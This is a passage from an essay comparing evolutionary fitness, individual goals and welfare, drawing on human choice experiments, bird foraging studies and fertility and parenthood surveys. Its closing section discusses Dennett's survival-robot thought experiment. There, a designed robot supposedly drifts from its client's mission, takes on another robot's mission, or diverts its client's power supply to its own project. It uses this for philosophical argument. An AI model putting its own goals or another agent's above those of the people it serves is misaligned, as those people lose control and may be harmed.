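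The model still separates fitness from welfare. A forager with the step fixed at 50 would be happy nearly every month in the valley where she could gather 150 kilos. But she would gather less, because she would hardly notice the difference between an average of 90 kilos and one of 150, and by assumption she would leave fewer descendants. The mathematics shows which forager's descendants would take over, but not that the contented one is irrational, because "efficiency" in the title means efficiency at achieving the aim that Rayo and Becker gave the designer. If the designer had cared only about how the forager felt, the best scale under the same two limits would have given her a happiness of 1 however much she gathered.

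## Experiments with people and animals

Experiments can test whether people and animals choose the way models of selection predict an evolved creature should. In one of the oldest experiments, a participant predicts dozens of times whether a red or a blue light will flash next. The red light flashes at random 70% of the time. People soon notice that red is more common, and most then guess red about 70% of the time and blue about 30%.

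This is probability matching. A matcher is right when she guesses red and red comes on (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or when she guesses blue and blue comes on (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so she is right 58% of the time. If she always guessed red, she would be right 70% of the time.

The sun-and-rain model explains how selection could favour mixing, but it doesn't fit the lights well, because a wrong guess costs the participant a little money and doesn't end her lineage. In *The smart potential behind probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) discuss another explanation, that people look for patterns even in random sequences. Someone who keeps trying out patterns will guess red about as often as red appears. There is some evidence for this in the finding that people who do a verbal memory task at the same time, and so presumably can't look for patterns, more consistently choose the more common light.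 Looking for patterns leads to fewer correct guesses here, but it could help wherever events do follow a pattern.

Matching may instead just be a mistake. People may expect about seven of the next ten flashes to be red, and so guess red about seven times. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* proposes a test to distinguish the two explanations. If people match because they are looking for patterns, they should do it less when no pattern could help them.

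### Who avoids matching

In 2003 West and Stanovich, the psychologists who defend the individual's standpoint, published experiments in which students imagined 60 rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones. The die was fair, so the rolls had no pattern to find. Students would win a dollar for each correct prediction. The instructions told them to assume that they wanted as much money as possible and to pick the best of five strategies. Always predicting red wins $40 on average, while matching (predicting red on two-thirds of the rolls and green on the rest) wins about $33.

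A third experiment used ten shuffled cards, seven marked "a" and three marked "b". Students guessed each card in turn and imagined winning $100 for every correct guess.

| Task | Students | Matched | Always chose the likelier outcome | Average SAT, matchers | Average SAT, maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die, first group | 445 | 168 | 150 | 1,161 | 1,215 |
| Die, second group | 715 | 260 | 280 | 1,152 | 1,196 |
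| Cards | 397 | 264 | 133 | 1,163 | 1,202 |

(The remaining students in the die experiments chose strategies that responded to runs of one colour. The table leaves out 25 students who did neither thing with the cards.)

The students reported their own scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. In each experiment, maximisers scored roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations higher than matchers. The two groups had taken about the same number of statistics courses, so being taught the answer doesn't by itself explain the difference.

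The second group also answered questions about their beliefs. More than 95% of the people who chose each strategy agreed that red was more likely on any one roll. But the matchers agreed much more strongly than the maximisers that they should predict red on two-thirds of the rolls because two-thirds would be red in the long run, with average ratings of 4.62 and 3.06 on a six-point scale. The matchers seem to have made a mistake by their own standard, because they knew red was more likely and had been given the goal, but chose a strategy that served it badly.

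It is less clear that matching is a mistake with the cards. Someone who says "a" ten times gets exactly seven right. A matcher averages only 5.8, but she has an 18% chance of getting more than seven, including a 1 in 120 chance of getting all ten. If she prefers a chance at a perfect score to the highest average winnings, matching is the better policy. This reason doesn't apply to the die, because always predicting red also gives the best chance of reaching any particular total.

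### What able people's answers can show

West and Stanovich call the maximising answer instrumentally rational and the matching answer evolutionarily rational. They interpret the SAT difference as a sign that people with more capacity for deliberate thought are less likely to rely on a mental shortcut. This fits their view that such people override evolved responses to pursue their own goals.

Stanovich and West had reported similar results in 2000 for a range of reasoning problems. In one problem, students judged whether "whales walk" follows from "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals". It does, though the conclusion is false. In another, they chose between two recommendations for a car, one from a large survey of owners and the other from a single emotional friend. Scores on several of these problems correlated at 0.25 to 0.40. If wrong answers were only lapses of attention, a mistake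 on one problem should barely predict a mistake on the next, so Stanovich and West concluded that lapses explain very little.

On several problems, including a version of the four-card puzzle that didn't involve enforcing a social rule, the most common answer differed from the one the most able students gave. This didn't happen on every problem, and the relationship between ability and answers can be weak. In the second die experiment, SAT scores correlated at −0.26 with the belief that the best method leaves room for intuition, so they accounted for about 7% of the variation in that belief.

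Stanovich and West use these correlations to help decide which answers are right. In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* (1999), they adopt Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's principle that the better people understand a correct rule of choice, the more they tend to follow it. They tested whether abler and more reflective people were more likely to give the textbook answers, and they also showed participants arguments for and against those answers. If people move towards an answer as they understand the problem better, that is some evidence that the answer is right.

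Always predicting red is the better strategy because it gets 40 predictions right on average and matching gets 33, not because able students tend to choose it. It would still be better if every able student matched. Able people can share a mistake, or be better at guessing what a psychologist wants to hear. Sex also predicted the answers, but that doesn't show which answer is rational. In the first die experiment 54% of the men and 27% of the women maximised, and allowing for SAT scores didn't remove the difference.

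The pattern of scores also doesn't show that anyone overrode an impulse to match. A student who chose red every time may have felt that impulse and resisted it, or may never have felt it. To tell which, an experimenter would have to observe people changing their minds.

Even if some students did override an evolved habit, the experiment is a poor example of a conflict between a person and her genes. Matching wins less money, and there is no reason to think it would give a student more descendants. At most, the habit helped her ancestors, which would make it an evolutionary mismatch, like the taste for cake.

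### Counting apple trees

Evolutionary psychologists reply that many experiments present information in a form our ancestors never encountered. For example, suppose 4% of the trees in an orchard are apple trees and 36% are cherry trees, and only these have red fruit. What is the chance that a tree with red fruit is an apple tree? Many people get questions like this wrong.

Now suppose you walk through the orchard and come across 50 trees with red fruit, 5 of them apple trees and 45 cherry trees. Most people can see that the chance that a tree with red fruit is an apple tree is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people answer such questions better when given counts like these, which they call *natural frequencies*, meaning the numbers of cases as you meet them. People's answers to the medical test problem described earlier improved in the same way.

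Cosmides and Tooby compare the percentages to sodium street lights, which make a green car look brown. Our colour vision works in sunlight from noon to dusk, but it didn't evolve for sodium lamps. They argue that our mechanisms for reasoning about chance similarly work well with counts rather than percentages.

The results certainly show that people can do better than the first experiments suggested, but they give weaker evidence about why. Counts also make the calculation easier, which would help even a mind with no special mechanism for frequencies. In the medical problem, a person working from percentages has to calculate 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), whereas a person working from counts needs only to see that about one in 51 positive results is true.

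The correct answer is also the same under both explanations. Cosmides and Tooby judge people's answers by probability theory, so this evidence supports their view of how the mind works but not a different standard of rationality. The practical lesson, which they also draw, is that doctors should give patients counts.

### Two descriptions of one disease

People's choices in the disease-framing problem are harder to attribute to difficult arithmetic. In 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. In one version, 400 people will die under program A, while program B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. About 80% chose program B.

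In the other version, program A will save 200 people, and program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. About 70% chose A. The programs are the same as before, and each leaves 200 people alive on average. If the people who saw the two versions were alike, at least half of them would have chosen differently with the other wording.

Cosmides and Tooby think the choices look irrational only because researchers had the wrong problem in mind, and that people may be responding sensibly to a problem our ancestors often faced. One such problem could come from foraging. Suppose a forager can have 2 kilos of food for certain, or a one-third chance of 6 kilos. If she needs 3 kilos to survive the week, she will starve if she takes the safe option, so she should gamble. If she needs only 2, she should play safe. Perhaps hearing that 400 "will die" makes the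 sure option seem too little, while hearing that 200 "will be saved" makes it seem enough.

This could explain why a mind that evolved to find food would react to the wording. But nobody in the disease problem needs a minimum number of survivors, and the wording doesn't change how many there will be. An official who wants the fewest deaths on average can reasonably choose either program, but that aim doesn't justify switching when someone replaces "saved" with "die".

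She might instead defend her choice by saying she took "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which really would make the sure option better in that version. Stanovich and West accept that people sometimes answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant to ask. Their other possible excuses are lapses, limited computing power and a wrong textbook standard. Kahneman joked that defenders of human rationality can always plead "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes". To avoid explaining every error away, researchers need independent evidence of what the chooser needed or understood. They can sometimes get evidence of an animal's needs because they control what it has eaten.

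### Starlings that walk or fly

A bird can't report its goal, so biologists propose a quantity that it might be maximising and check whether its choices fit. Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, let starlings earn food either by walking, which takes little energy but brings in food slowly, or by flying, which is faster but takes more energy. They set the amount of flying needed for one reward at 11 levels, and at each level they adjusted the walking until the bird chose the two equally often. They compared these points of indifference with the predictions of three theories.

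Some invented figures show how the theories differ. All are in units of energy per minute, except efficiency, which is energy gained divided by energy spent.

| | Gained | Spent | Net gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Short flights | 12 | 5 | 7 | 2.4 |
| Long flights | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.6 |

A bird that maximises its gross gain will fly whether the flights are short or long, and one that maximises efficiency will always walk. A bird that maximises its net gain will fly when the flights are short and walk when they are long. The net rate of gain predicted the starlings' choices best.

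The result suggests that starlings take account of how much energy they spend as well as how much they gain, and do so quite accurately. It fits the idea that selection shaped their foraging. It also fits the claim that they are consistent choosers in the economist's sense, since a bird that ranks options by net gain has a single ordering. But a consistent bird could also have ranked them by gross gain, so consistency alone didn't predict the result.

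### The third flower

The choices of rufous hummingbirds seemed to conflict with both ideas. In 1999 Hurly and Oseen offered wild birds artificial flowers with the same average amount of nectar but different amounts of variation. The birds preferred the steadier of two types, but when offered three, they preferred the type with intermediate variation. Only four birds took part in both tests, but all four chose the intermediate flower a larger share of the time when there were three types.

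This breaks a rule called *regularity*, which is that adding an option should never raise the share of choices an existing option gets. Suppose you order fish half the time when the choice is fish or pasta. If the restaurant adds soup, you may order fish less often, but it would be odd to order it more often.

Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, ran a larger test with 16 wild birds in Alberta. They drilled wells in a plastic plate, marked them with coloured rings and filled them with sugar solution:

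- The *target* held 15 microlitres at 40% sugar.
- The *competitor* held 45 microlitres at 30%.
- The *decoy* held 10 microlitres at 35%, so it was worse than the target in both respects but sweeter than the competitor.

In experiments, adding a decoy like this makes people choose the target more often. Marketers have found the effect with beer, batteries and baked beans. In an experiment with birds, each bird made at least 150 choices between the target and the competitor with the decoy present, and at least 150 without it.

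The decoy shifted the birds' choices in the opposite direction, strengthening their preference for the competitor over the target. Seven of the 16 birds broke regularity, six of them by choosing the competitor a larger share of the time when the decoy was there. With or without the decoy, the birds preferred the competitor to the target, and they preferred both to the decoy. Bateson and colleagues inferred that hummingbirds judge a flower partly by comparing it with the others available, instead of giving it a fixed value. The same three researchers reported another experiment in *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds*. They again gave birds choices modelled on the human ones, and this time the results resembled those from people.

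### How hunger can imitate inconsistency

Someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterwards isn't inconsistent, because she is no longer hungry. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that changes in hunger were likewise affecting preferences in the animal experiments. A psychologist can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn by eating from them. If one set of options provides less food, the animal is hungrier when the experimenter tests it.

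Researchers trained starlings on two options. One gave more food after a longer wait, such as five units after ten seconds, and the other gave less food after a shorter wait, such as two units after four seconds. The researchers also added one of two decoys. Both decoys were poor options, but one provided much more food over a whole session than the other.

The experimenters first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food to copy the difference in intake that the decoys would have caused. The birds that got less extra food had a stronger preference for the larger reward, so hunger alone could shift their choices. Then the experimenters used the decoys with two groups of six birds. In the group whose total intake could vary, preferences shifted in the same direction, though the main comparison was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). When they gave the other group extra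 food to equalise intake, they found no difference.

Six birds are too few to rule out a small effect of the decoy itself. The most useful further check compared choices with and without the decoy during the same stage of training, when the birds' intake was the same. The decoy's presence during the choice made no detectable difference in either group.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain the results for hummingbirds. Bateson and colleagues calculated that the target, competitor and decoy provided 81.9, 92.0 and 59.5 joules per second. A bird that divides its visits equally between the target and competitor averages about 87. If it makes a fifth of its visits to the decoy, the average falls to about 81.5. A hungrier bird may have more reason to favour the richest flower, but this hasn't been shown for those birds, because nobody equalised their food intake.

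They make a similar suggestion about grey jays, which hoard food. In an earlier experiment, one group of jays had collected about 62 raisins before the crucial test and the other about 25. The jays with fewer raisins were more willing to go deep into a tube, where a jay may feel less safe, to get three raisins instead of one. The experimenters interpreted this as inconsistent valuation, but these jays may have just needed more food.

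Other work supports the idea that an animal's situation affects its choices. Cognition in the Wild's *Risk Sensitivity* (2015) describes hummingbirds choosing between green flowers with 30% sugar and blue flowers with 50% sugar half the time and 10% the other half. The birds preferred the consistent green flowers, especially when rewards were poor or had recently been poor.

This can be consistent with the forager who gambles when she is short of food, since a bird that will just survive on the steady flower has a lot to lose from a gamble, while one that would starve on it has nothing to lose. But if hunger can push choices either way, it is too easy to use as an explanation after the fact. Schuck-Paim and colleagues admit that the direction of its effect is hard to predict, and they don't claim that it explains every reported inconsistency. Their experiment is convincing mainly because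 they changed the birds' food intake themselves.

In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik later found evidence that starlings choose consistently between options that differ in how long food takes to arrive and how likely it is to arrive. This doesn't settle how the hummingbirds weighed volume and sweetness.

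### Giving up food for useless news

Starlings can also make consistent choices that lose them a lot of food. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered six birds two options, each with a ten-second wait. The first gave food 20% of the time, and a signal at the start of the wait told the bird whether food was coming. The second gave food 50% of the time but left the bird in doubt until the end. The signal was no use, because the bird had to wait whether or not food was coming.

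The birds chose the first option 99.9% of the time. They kept choosing it when the experimenters cut its chance of food to 10%, which meant giving up 80% of the food they could have had. They preferred the other option only when the first never gave food. They also understood the signals, since when they could choose between them, they preferred the one for certain food and avoided the one for no food.

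Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the same preference would help a predator in the wild, which can give up a chase as soon as it knows the prey will escape. If a full chase takes ten seconds, ten chases of the first kind of prey yield two catches in 20 seconds, because the predator abandons the other eight immediately. Ten chases of the second kind yield five catches in 100 seconds, half the rate. When the experimenters delayed the signal until just before the outcome, too late to save a predator any time, the strong preference for the unlikely reward disappeared.

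This calculation leaves out the time spent finding prey. If each search takes longer than about three and a third seconds, the second kind of prey brings in more food overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that starlings ignore search time when they choose between two options at once. Their argument therefore explains the birds' habit as the product of a mechanism that often works, but doesn't show that the habit would be best in every natural setting.

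The starling has failed badly by its own standard if its only goal is food. If it also likes knowing early, it gave up food for something else it wanted. Its choices fit either description. A person in the same position could tell us whether she regretted the lost meals, though she might be wrong about why she chose as she did.

### What the experiments measure

The starling experiments measured food and energy, and most of the human ones measured correct answers or imaginary money. These are indirect measures of fitness and welfare. More energy usually helps a bird to leave descendants, but the place where a starling can feed at the highest net rate may also be where hawks hunt. The hummingbirds in Alberta were mostly males defending territories, and how many offspring a male has depends on finding mates as well as nectar.

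The link with welfare is just as weak. A student who says "red" sixty times wins more money but may be bored. A patient who hears that about one in 51 positive tests is correct will understand her own result better and probably worry less, but the experiment tested only arithmetic.

Food and money are also useful for nearly everything. A starling that gives up 80% of its food is likely to do worse by fitness, by its goal of eating and by how it feels, so we can't use its mistake, if it is one, to decide which of those standards should define rationality. The standards conflict over decisions such as whether to have children, but these are hard to study experimentally because their effects take decades to appear and no experimenter can assign people at random to have four children or none.

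## Births, wealth and life satisfaction: the gap in population data

Researchers can use records of births, incomes and moods to study whether people in rich countries have the number of children that would leave them the most descendants, and whether people with children live better than people without. These records can partly replace experiments that nobody can run.

Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, suggests that the large fall in births while living standards rose is the hardest thing for any model of fertility to explain. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe a decline from more than four children per woman to around two. Biologists became interested after Vining pointed out in 1986 that high-status families in modern societies weren't using their extra resources to have more children.

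In pre-industrial societies, men with more wealth or power consistently had more children. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) report that studies of modern societies show either no relationship or a negative one. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had left high school early had 2.77 children on average, while those with graduate degrees had 1.43.

A small family isn't necessarily bad for fitness. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a creature that reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world, because parents also have to keep their offspring alive and equip them to reproduce. So we need to know whether modern parents have few children because this leaves them more descendants later.

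### Do small families catch up?

Suppose one couple has two children and another has four. The first couple can spend twice as much on each child, and their children may be healthier, find partners more easily and have larger families themselves. But to match the second couple's number of great-grandchildren, the first couple's children and grandchildren would each need to have about 41% more offspring than the second couple's (2 × 1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 4).

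Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for an advantage of this kind among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1995. According to Kaplan and Lancaster's later summary, men with more than twelve children had the most grandchildren, but the most common number of children was two. Men who grew up in large families tended to earn less, but they did not tend to have fewer children.

The researchers studied no women and counted descendants only as far as grandchildren, so they could have missed a benefit that appeared later. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, looked further ahead. They started with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find their descendants born up to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children these people's parents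 had, and what work the head of the household did.

Children from small families did better at school and at work. The table gives the advantages in standard deviations, adjusted for birthweight, the mother's age and other features of early life.

| Outcome | 1–2 children in the family rather than 7 or more | Parents in higher non-manual rather than unskilled work |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | 0.33 | 0.41 |
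| Entering university | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Family income | 0.21 | 0.77 |

A small family helped most when the parents already had good jobs. The benefits also reached later generations but faded. The size of the original family accounted for 2.0% of the variation in education among the people born in 1915–1929, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

But this success didn't produce more descendants. Beyond the first generation, coming from a small family didn't improve people's chances of surviving to 16 or marrying by 40, or lead to larger families. Goodman and colleagues also found that the more children the original 13,672 people had, the more grandchildren and great-grandchildren they had. The relationship was almost a straight line, with no peak at a moderate number of children and no levelling off among the largest families. Yet the original group had only 1.7 children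 on average.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's fitness. For every living descendant, they multiplied the number of further children expected by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, then added up the results. For example, a granddaughter who can expect two more children adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, while a 60-year-old daughter adds nothing. This score correlated at 0.84 with the person's number of children. Part of that correlation is automatic, because childless people must score zero, but it would have been much weaker if the grandchildren of people with many children had rarely had children themselves.

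High-status families had fewer great-great-grandchildren by 2009, mainly because each generation started having children later. This needn't be a disadvantage, because in a population that has too few children to replace itself, a lineage with short generations may shrink sooner.

A more serious problem is that people weren't assigned their family sizes. Couples who had seven children may have been unusually healthy, or unusually good at managing a crowded house. A typical couple who stopped at two might not have had as many grandchildren per child if they had gone on to seven. But they would have had to do far worse with seven than the actual large families did for two to be the best number. The study also covers one generation from one part of Sweden, and Goodman and colleagues call for similar work elsewhere.

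The registers don't measure *inclusive* fitness either, because they don't show how many nieces and nephews exist thanks to a childless aunt. To make up for each child she didn't have, she would have to help a full sibling have two extra children. A particular aunt might do this, but it can't explain low fertility in general. If most people were having fewer children to help their siblings have more, the siblings' extra children would keep the average from being so low.

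The evidence in both studies went against the hypothesis that small families maximise long-term fitness. Parents who limit the size of their families seem to improve their children's prospects but end up with fewer descendants.

### Comparing parents with other people

More children would probably have raised most of these Swedes' fitness, but they wouldn't necessarily have enjoyed life more. Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues (2026), in *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?*, expected parents to be happier, because they see positive emotions as adaptations that reward people for doing what raises their fitness. They tested this with answers from 5,556 people in ten countries, including China, Peru, Poland and Turkey.

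| Measure | Parents | Others | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (0–10) | 6.81 | 6.18 | 0.32 (−0.33 to 0.97) |
| Life satisfaction (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.20 | 0.03 (−0.37 to 0.42) |
| Meaning in life (1–7) | 4.57 | 4.09 | 0.90 (0.58 to 1.22) |

Parents had higher raw scores on all three measures, but they were also more likely to have a partner, and people with partners tend to be happier. Once Apostolou and colleagues allowed for age, sex and relationships, only the difference in sense of meaning remained clear. Parents in couples were also less satisfied with their relationships than childless people in couples.

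These results don't show that children make no difference to happiness. The interval for happiness includes a gain of almost a full point, and the participants were volunteers rather than a representative sample. Adjusting for relationships could also hide a real benefit, since children reduce the risk of divorce and parents may be happier partly because they still have a partner.

The result for meaning is also hard to interpret. Apostolou and colleagues call the difference small, but 0.90 is nearly a full standard deviation on this measure. However, when they analysed the countries separately, the difference was statistically clear only in Greece. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, partly because Hudde (2025), in *Parenthood in Europe*, also found that parents report more meaning in life but not more life satisfaction.

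Hudde doesn't think that parents have to choose between happiness and meaning. The Star's *Being parents doesn't make people happier, but it adds meaning* (2025) quotes him as saying that good conditions in society can make both possible. It also reports that the researchers want family policies that reduce time pressure and give parents more financial help.

Surveys like these are also poor tests of whether *fitness* makes people happy. *Parenthood and life satisfaction in older age* uses a European survey and counts as a parent anyone who has ever lived with a child of their own, a stepchild, an adopted or foster child, or a partner's child. This includes a stepfather with no genetic descendants but excludes a sperm donor with ten if he has never lived with a child. Apostolou and colleagues didn't record how many children people had, so they couldn't compare a parent of one with a parent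 of six.

### Following the same people over time

Cheerful people may find it easier to attract a partner and start a family, so researchers who compare parents with childless people can mistake this earlier cheerfulness for an effect of children. They can avoid the mistake by following the same people from before a birth until after it and measuring how each person changes.

Rizzi (2015) did this with data from the Swiss Household Panel, in a country that gives families little state support. Life satisfaction fell considerably in the years after a birth. After a first child, it fell more for highly educated women than for less educated ones. *The psychological impact of first-time childbirth on parents* uses the same kind of comparison, and its main analysis finds an increase in depressive mood but no clear change in happiness. When the researchers allowed for separate changes over time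 in each village, the estimated increase in depressive mood fell by more than half and could have been due to chance.

Part of the reason may be that the good and bad effects of children cancel out. Sutherland's *How Children Affect Parents' Life Satisfaction* describes work by the sociologist Matthias Pollmann-Schult, who followed people in Germany and found that parenthood would raise life satisfaction if raising children didn't take so much time and money. Parents can earn less and stay at home, or keep earning and put up with more stress.

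The results also depend on which earlier years researchers use for comparison, because satisfaction often rises before a birth. Suppose a woman usually rates her life at 7.0, but gives it 7.4 while pregnant and 7.1 when the child is two. Her final rating is 0.3 lower than during the pregnancy but 0.1 higher than usual. People also tend to have children when other things are going well, such as after a new marriage or when they have a secure job, and their pleasure in these things would have faded anyway.

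Most studies of this kind cover only the years around the birth. A parent who is exhausted at thirty-five may be very glad of her children at seventy, and a childless person's feelings may change too. Following people for longer would help, but nobody can observe how satisfied a mother would have been at seventy without her children.

### Feelings during the day

Parents' feelings from moment to moment may also differ from their judgments of their lives as a whole. Apostolou and colleagues describe a study in which 329 American adults reported their feelings whenever a pager went off at random during one week. Parents reported more happiness, positive emotion and meaning than non-parents did. Parents who recalled a day also reported feeling happier while caring for their children than during their other activities.

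The second finding compares parents with themselves, so differences in personality can't explain it. But a father may enjoy an hour in the park with his son more than his commute and still have had better days before he became a father, when he slept eight hours. To find out whether children improve the day overall, we would have to compare whole days with and without children.

Apostolou and colleagues think short-lived pleasures explain why parents speak so warmly of children without scoring much higher on general measures of well-being. If a daughter's graduation made her parents happy for ever, they would have less reason to help her with whatever came next, whereas a burst of pride that fades keeps them trying. This is close to Rayo and Becker's model, in which happiness returns to its old level after an improvement. The idea is reasonable, but Apostolou and colleagues couldn't test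 it because they didn't know the children's ages or what had happened to them.

They doubt that mismatch explains the result, because that would require modern conditions to stop our emotions from registering how children benefit our fitness. But modern conditions could also simply offset the pleasure of having children. A mother may enjoy her baby as much as her ancestors enjoyed theirs, but be more tired than they were because her own mother lives 300 miles away.

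### Does low mood lead to fewer children?

Mood can affect whether people have children, as well as the other way round. Happier couples are more likely to become parents, which suggests that low mood may lead people to have fewer children. But low mood and childlessness can go together for several reasons. A depressed man may find it harder to find a partner, a woman who wanted children may be sad because she has none, and poverty can make people both miserable and reluctant to start a family.

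We also can't learn much about clinical depression or anxiety from findings about ordinary happiness. An anxious temperament might have helped our ancestors to reproduce, as with the walker who jumps away from every stick. If anxious people have fewer children today, their anxiety may be bad for both their fitness and their welfare, but it could still be bad for their welfare if they have more.

### Three explanations of small families

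Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, explain low fertility as a mismatch. For most of our history, people's wealth was mainly the food they could get. A well-fed woman was more likely to conceive, so extra income led to more children without any planning. Money and land don't affect conception in this way.

People also evolved to invest in their children's skills when this brought good returns. In a hunting band, a boy might learn to track animals, which helped him feed a family. In a modern economy, more schooling keeps raising a child's earnings, so parents keep paying for it. They also spend longer on their own education, start families later and have fewer children. This explanation fits the Swedish results well, since small families raised the status of their descendants but not the number. The fit isn't a conclusive test,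 and Kaplan and colleagues say they did some of their own analyses before forming the hypotheses.

Contraception can't fully explain the mismatch. Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that when people first had wealth to pass on, they may have begun to have fewer descendants than they could. Some herders, for example, seem to marry fewer wives than they can afford so that each child inherits more animals. European landowners later kept estates together by leaving most of the land to one heir, and some of the other children became priests or nuns.

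A second explanation is that people have few children because they want other things, as with a woman who is glad she never had any. This is compatible with mismatch, since evolved desires for status, comfort and sex no longer lead to large families. But if this were the whole explanation, people would usually have as many children as they wanted. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many educated people have fewer than they want, because they spend years studying and looking for a suitable partner while their fertility declines. For a lawyer who wanted two children but started at thirty-nine and could have only one, the outcome is worse by her own standard as well as for her fitness.

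The third explanation is cultural transmission, in which people learn from those around them how many children to want. American-born women whose families came from countries with higher birth rates tend to have more children, even among women with the same number of siblings. Modern life may also have changed whom people learn from. Relatives tend to encourage each other to have children more than friends and colleagues do, and people now spend much less of their time with relatives.

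However, parents don't seem to pass on family size very reliably. In the Swedish study, people from families of seven or more children had only about 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, a difference that could be due to chance. Higher death rates in large families hid part of the effect, but the small difference still suggests that the wider society influenced people more than their parents' example did.

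These explanations work best together, because mismatch can explain why evolved desires no longer lead to many descendants, and culture can explain why people with similar incomes want different numbers of children. A person's goals are no less her own if either explanation is true.

### What follows about people without children

The evidence that childless people sacrifice fitness is strong, but this is a mistake only for those who want descendants. The happiness studies can't show that the woman who is glad she never had children was irrational either. They find that parents are, on average, little or no more satisfied with their lives. Even a large average advantage might not apply to her, since most parents wanted children and she didn't. Likewise, a finding that parents were less happy would not show that a couple who longed for a baby should have stayed childless.

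Even the lawyer who wanted two children was not necessarily irrational. She may have known the risk and thought her training was worth it, or she may not have met anyone she wanted to have children with. To show that she made a mistake, we would need to know what she wanted at the time, what she believed about her chances and what options she had, and birth registers don't include this information.

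Parents may also care about things that a happiness scale doesn't measure. According to *Parenthood and Women's Subjective Well-being in a Low-income, High-fertility Context* (Hayford, Badolato and Agadjanian, 2025), most people in countries with low birth rates still want children, presumably because they expect parenthood to be pleasant or rewarding. Some of them may be wrong about how happy it will make them. But a father who rates his life at 7 both before and after his daughter's birth might truthfully say that he wouldn't give her up for a 9. A hedonist would say he is turning down a better life. He is right by his own goals, though, because he wants his daughter to exist and do well, and not only to feel good about it.

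## Designed agents: the designer's objective, the agent's goal and its welfare

The father who wouldn't give up his daughter for a happier life has no designer, and neither does a starling. But when people build an agent, somebody wants it for a purpose, and we can ask whether that purpose is the right standard for judging what the agent does.

### Dennett's survival robot

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a thought experiment in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to have your body frozen in a capsule that will wake you in 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four hundred years, and you can't rely on distant descendants to look after it.

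You could put the capsule in a fixed building with a good supply of water and sunlight, but the building couldn't move if someone decided to run a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot around the capsule, which can look for energy and get out of danger. Dennett compares the fixed building to a plant and the robot to an animal.

You will be unconscious, so you can't steer the robot. You also can't list the right responses in advance, because you don't know what will happen. Other people have had the same idea, so your robot will compete with theirs for energy. Some of those robots will be useful allies and others will be parasites, and yours will have no foolproof way of telling them apart. It has to make its own plans and take risks.

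The robot therefore works out secondary goals from its main goal of keeping you safe. It may spend a century on a project you never imagined, and some of its projects will be bad ideas. Another robot may even persuade it to put a different mission first.

Dennett used this story to attack the view, held by philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor, that everything inside an artefact has only borrowed meaning, while human thoughts have meaning of their own. The word "milk" on a shopping list has borrowed meaning, since it means milk only because people use it that way. On this view, which Dennett calls "client centrism", if something in the robot seems to represent danger, it does so only because of what you intended, however far the robot has departed from your plans.

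Dennett objects that you are a survival machine too, "designed" to preserve your genes until they can replicate. If the meanings in a survival machine always belong to its client, your own thoughts get their meaning only from your genes. Dennett expects readers to find this unacceptable, and recommends accepting that a sophisticated enough robot has real thoughts as well.

A client centrist could reply that nobody can borrow meaning from something that has none. You had thoughts before you built the robot, but genes never had any. I think Dennett has the stronger argument. If creatures with real thoughts came from genes that had none, then having thoughts doesn't depend on having a designer who thinks, and it would be odd if having such a designer made thoughts impossible. Fred Dretske suggested a compromise, that an artefact couldn't have meaning of its own when it was created but could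 acquire it by interacting with the world. Dennett doubts that there is any sharp threshold, and cares more about whether the robot can respond flexibly to whatever happens next.

Stanovich applies the story to people in *The Robot's Rebellion*, where people are the robots and their genes are the clients. He adds that people are the only robots so far to have discovered that their interests differ from those of their replicators. Dennett's robot, by contrast, might drift from its mission without noticing.

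A robot could have real thoughts about danger, though, without anything being good or bad for it. It could still have goals of its own, and these are enough to raise the problem of how to judge it. Suppose two such robots each let their client thaw in 2250. The first still wanted to protect its client, but trusted a parasite that promised to share fuel. The second had come to care more about guarding a reservoir, and gave the capsule's power supply to the pumps. Both clients are dead, but only the first robot has failed by its own standard, and even it may have taken a reasonable risk.

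### A designer with real intentions

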